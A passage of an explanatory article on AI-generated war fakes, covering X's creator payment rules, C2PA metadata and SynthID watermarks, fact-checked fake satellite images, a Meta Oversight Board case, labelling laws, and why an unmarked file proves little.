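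X has disclosed more about other kinds of abuse. In July 2026 it began using Grok to remove accounts from the payment program if they beg for likes and follows (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). Bier also said that X had found 1.5 million copied posts in one cycle and would send more than $1 million in payments to the original posters (Сизов, 2026, *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент*). If those figures cover the same posts, the average copy earned about 70 cents. Posting fakes for money would then be worthwhile only for people who post a lot or occasionally go viral, and those people's posts are the most likely to get Community Notes.

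In August X announced that it was ending revenue sharing because, its head of creators said, the incentives had become "misaligned" (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*). The replacement, X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, keeps the March rule and closes some of its gaps. X won't pay for downloaded and reuploaded clips, misleading content or any post with a helpful Community Note. Someone who presents the 2015 fire as a new attack should therefore earn nothing if X detects the false claim.

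The emphasis on originality could backfire, though. X's software can recognize a recycled explosion video as a copy, but not a newly generated one. X also excludes content "created or posted using automated means", which might cover AI video, but its separate rule for war videos implies that AI-generated ones are acceptable if disclosed. Unless X enforces its ban on misleading content, people now have a financial reason to generate a video rather than reuse an old clip.

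Some platforms avoid this problem by refusing to pay for AI content at all. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found such bans at Medium, Pixiv and Reddit. A platform with a total ban doesn't have to judge whether a video is misleading, but it still has to detect that the video is AI-generated, and war videos mostly spread on other platforms. X's rule also doesn't apply to Facebook, where content farms were still posting videos of invented American soldiers in October 2026.

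Payment rules have no real wartime precedent, because people earned nothing by repeating rumors in conversation. When Britain punished careless talk in 1940, it frightened people who had only complained. Withholding payment from an account is a much milder penalty and doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

### How a file carries a mark

One way to mark a file's origin is with metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this. A tool that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made the file, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. A platform can then check the signature and label the post. If someone has changed the picture without adding to the record, the code no longer matches. But a screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't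 include the record.

The other way to mark an AI image is to put a watermark in the picture itself. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image in a pattern that people can't see but Google's detector can. Because the pattern is in the picture, it can survive copying that strips out metadata. But the detector finds only this pattern, so it can't identify AI images from companies that use a different mark or none.

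Investigators checked two fake satellite pictures from the Iran war for the SynthID watermark. AFP detected it in one that supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved the real planes elsewhere. The image also contained gibberish coordinates. The watermark had been there from the start, but the picture still spread on Instagram, Threads and X because somebody had to look for the mark. Ordinary users can check for it with the "About this image" option in Google's reverse image search, according to Full Fact.

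The other picture, posted by the Tehran Times, supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Summers ran it through Google's detector, which reported that Google's AI had made "all or part" of it, but not which part. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025 of an American naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. Cars were parked in identical positions in the real picture and the supposed aftermath. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* notes about another case that a watermark can't distinguish a wholly invented image from an altered real one.

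Viewers who learned from the watermark result that the picture was fake still didn't know what had happened. They would have been wrong to conclude that Iran had missed both bases. Al Jazeera reported that two Iranian missiles had hit the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images showed damage to the one in Bahrain.

### Uneven labels and new laws

Marks on AI files can help most viewers only if platforms detect them. Indicator's October 2025 audit, which Silverman and Mantzarlis summarize, found that AI companies apply metadata unevenly and that platforms detect it inconsistently. X relies partly on this metadata to enforce its payment rule.

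Meta can automatically label only still images as AI-generated. For video and audio, it relies on uploaders to disclose the AI, which people trying to deceive are unlikely to do. In June 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, examined one such case. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source had posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", without disclosing the AI. Six users reported the video, and software sent it to fact-checkers the same day, but nobody reviewed it. It drew more than 700,000 views.

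The board decided that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which only Meta's in-house policy staff can add. The board's questions about who ran the page had more effect, because they led Meta to investigate and disable three accounts for faking engagement and misrepresenting themselves. This removed the video and the page, which had been eligible to earn money through Facebook. Looking at how an account behaves can therefore work even when nobody can prove what is in the video.

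Some governments now require labels on AI-generated content. Vietnam has required clear labels on photorealistic AI content since 1 March 2026. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative tools to mark their output so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose that they are deepfakes. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

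These laws mainly bind companies and publishers that are willing to obey them. They could still help with fakes like the Russian flag videos, whose makers apparently used commercial tools. If those tools mark every file, the marks will be evidence of AI use unless the makers remove them. GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, reports that some AI videos of the war in Ukraine still showed the logo of OpenAI's Sora, while others seemed to have lost it. It also reports that AFP found many online tutorials on removing the logo.

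### Why an unmarked file proves nothing

An unmarked video could be real, or its maker could have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one. Suppose that half of 1,000 war videos are AI-generated and that 60 percent of those carry a readable mark. Checking for marks identifies 300 AI-generated videos, but 200 of the 700 unmarked videos, or 29 percent, are also AI-generated. If only 20 percent of the AI-generated videos carry a mark, 400 of the 900 unmarked ones are AI-generated, or 44 percent, which is only slightly below the 50 percent a viewer could have assumed without checking. The second case is more realistic for people who set out to deceive.

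Another approach is to mark real footage. A camera or phone signs each picture when it takes it, and later edits add to the record. A valid signature is evidence that a picture came from a camera, while an unsigned picture remains unconfirmed. Photographers also want to keep the signature, unlike forgers, who want to remove the marks from AI files. If the photographer at the Minab graves had used such a camera, the accusation that the picture was AI-generated would have been much easier to answer. The signature wouldn't prove that the caption was true, and someone could still photograph a staged scene or a screen.

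Marking fakes has no precedent in the rumors of 1942, but marking real footage has a rough one. The OWI advised people to disbelieve sensational stories that had not appeared in the press. This made publication a kind of mark of authenticity, which failed when censors kept a true story out. Signed photographs that record the time, place and device would have a similar weakness. Such a record could have identified the people in Shiraz who secretly photographed blood on the pavement, but if they had switched it off, their pictures would have looked no more trustworthy than fakes.
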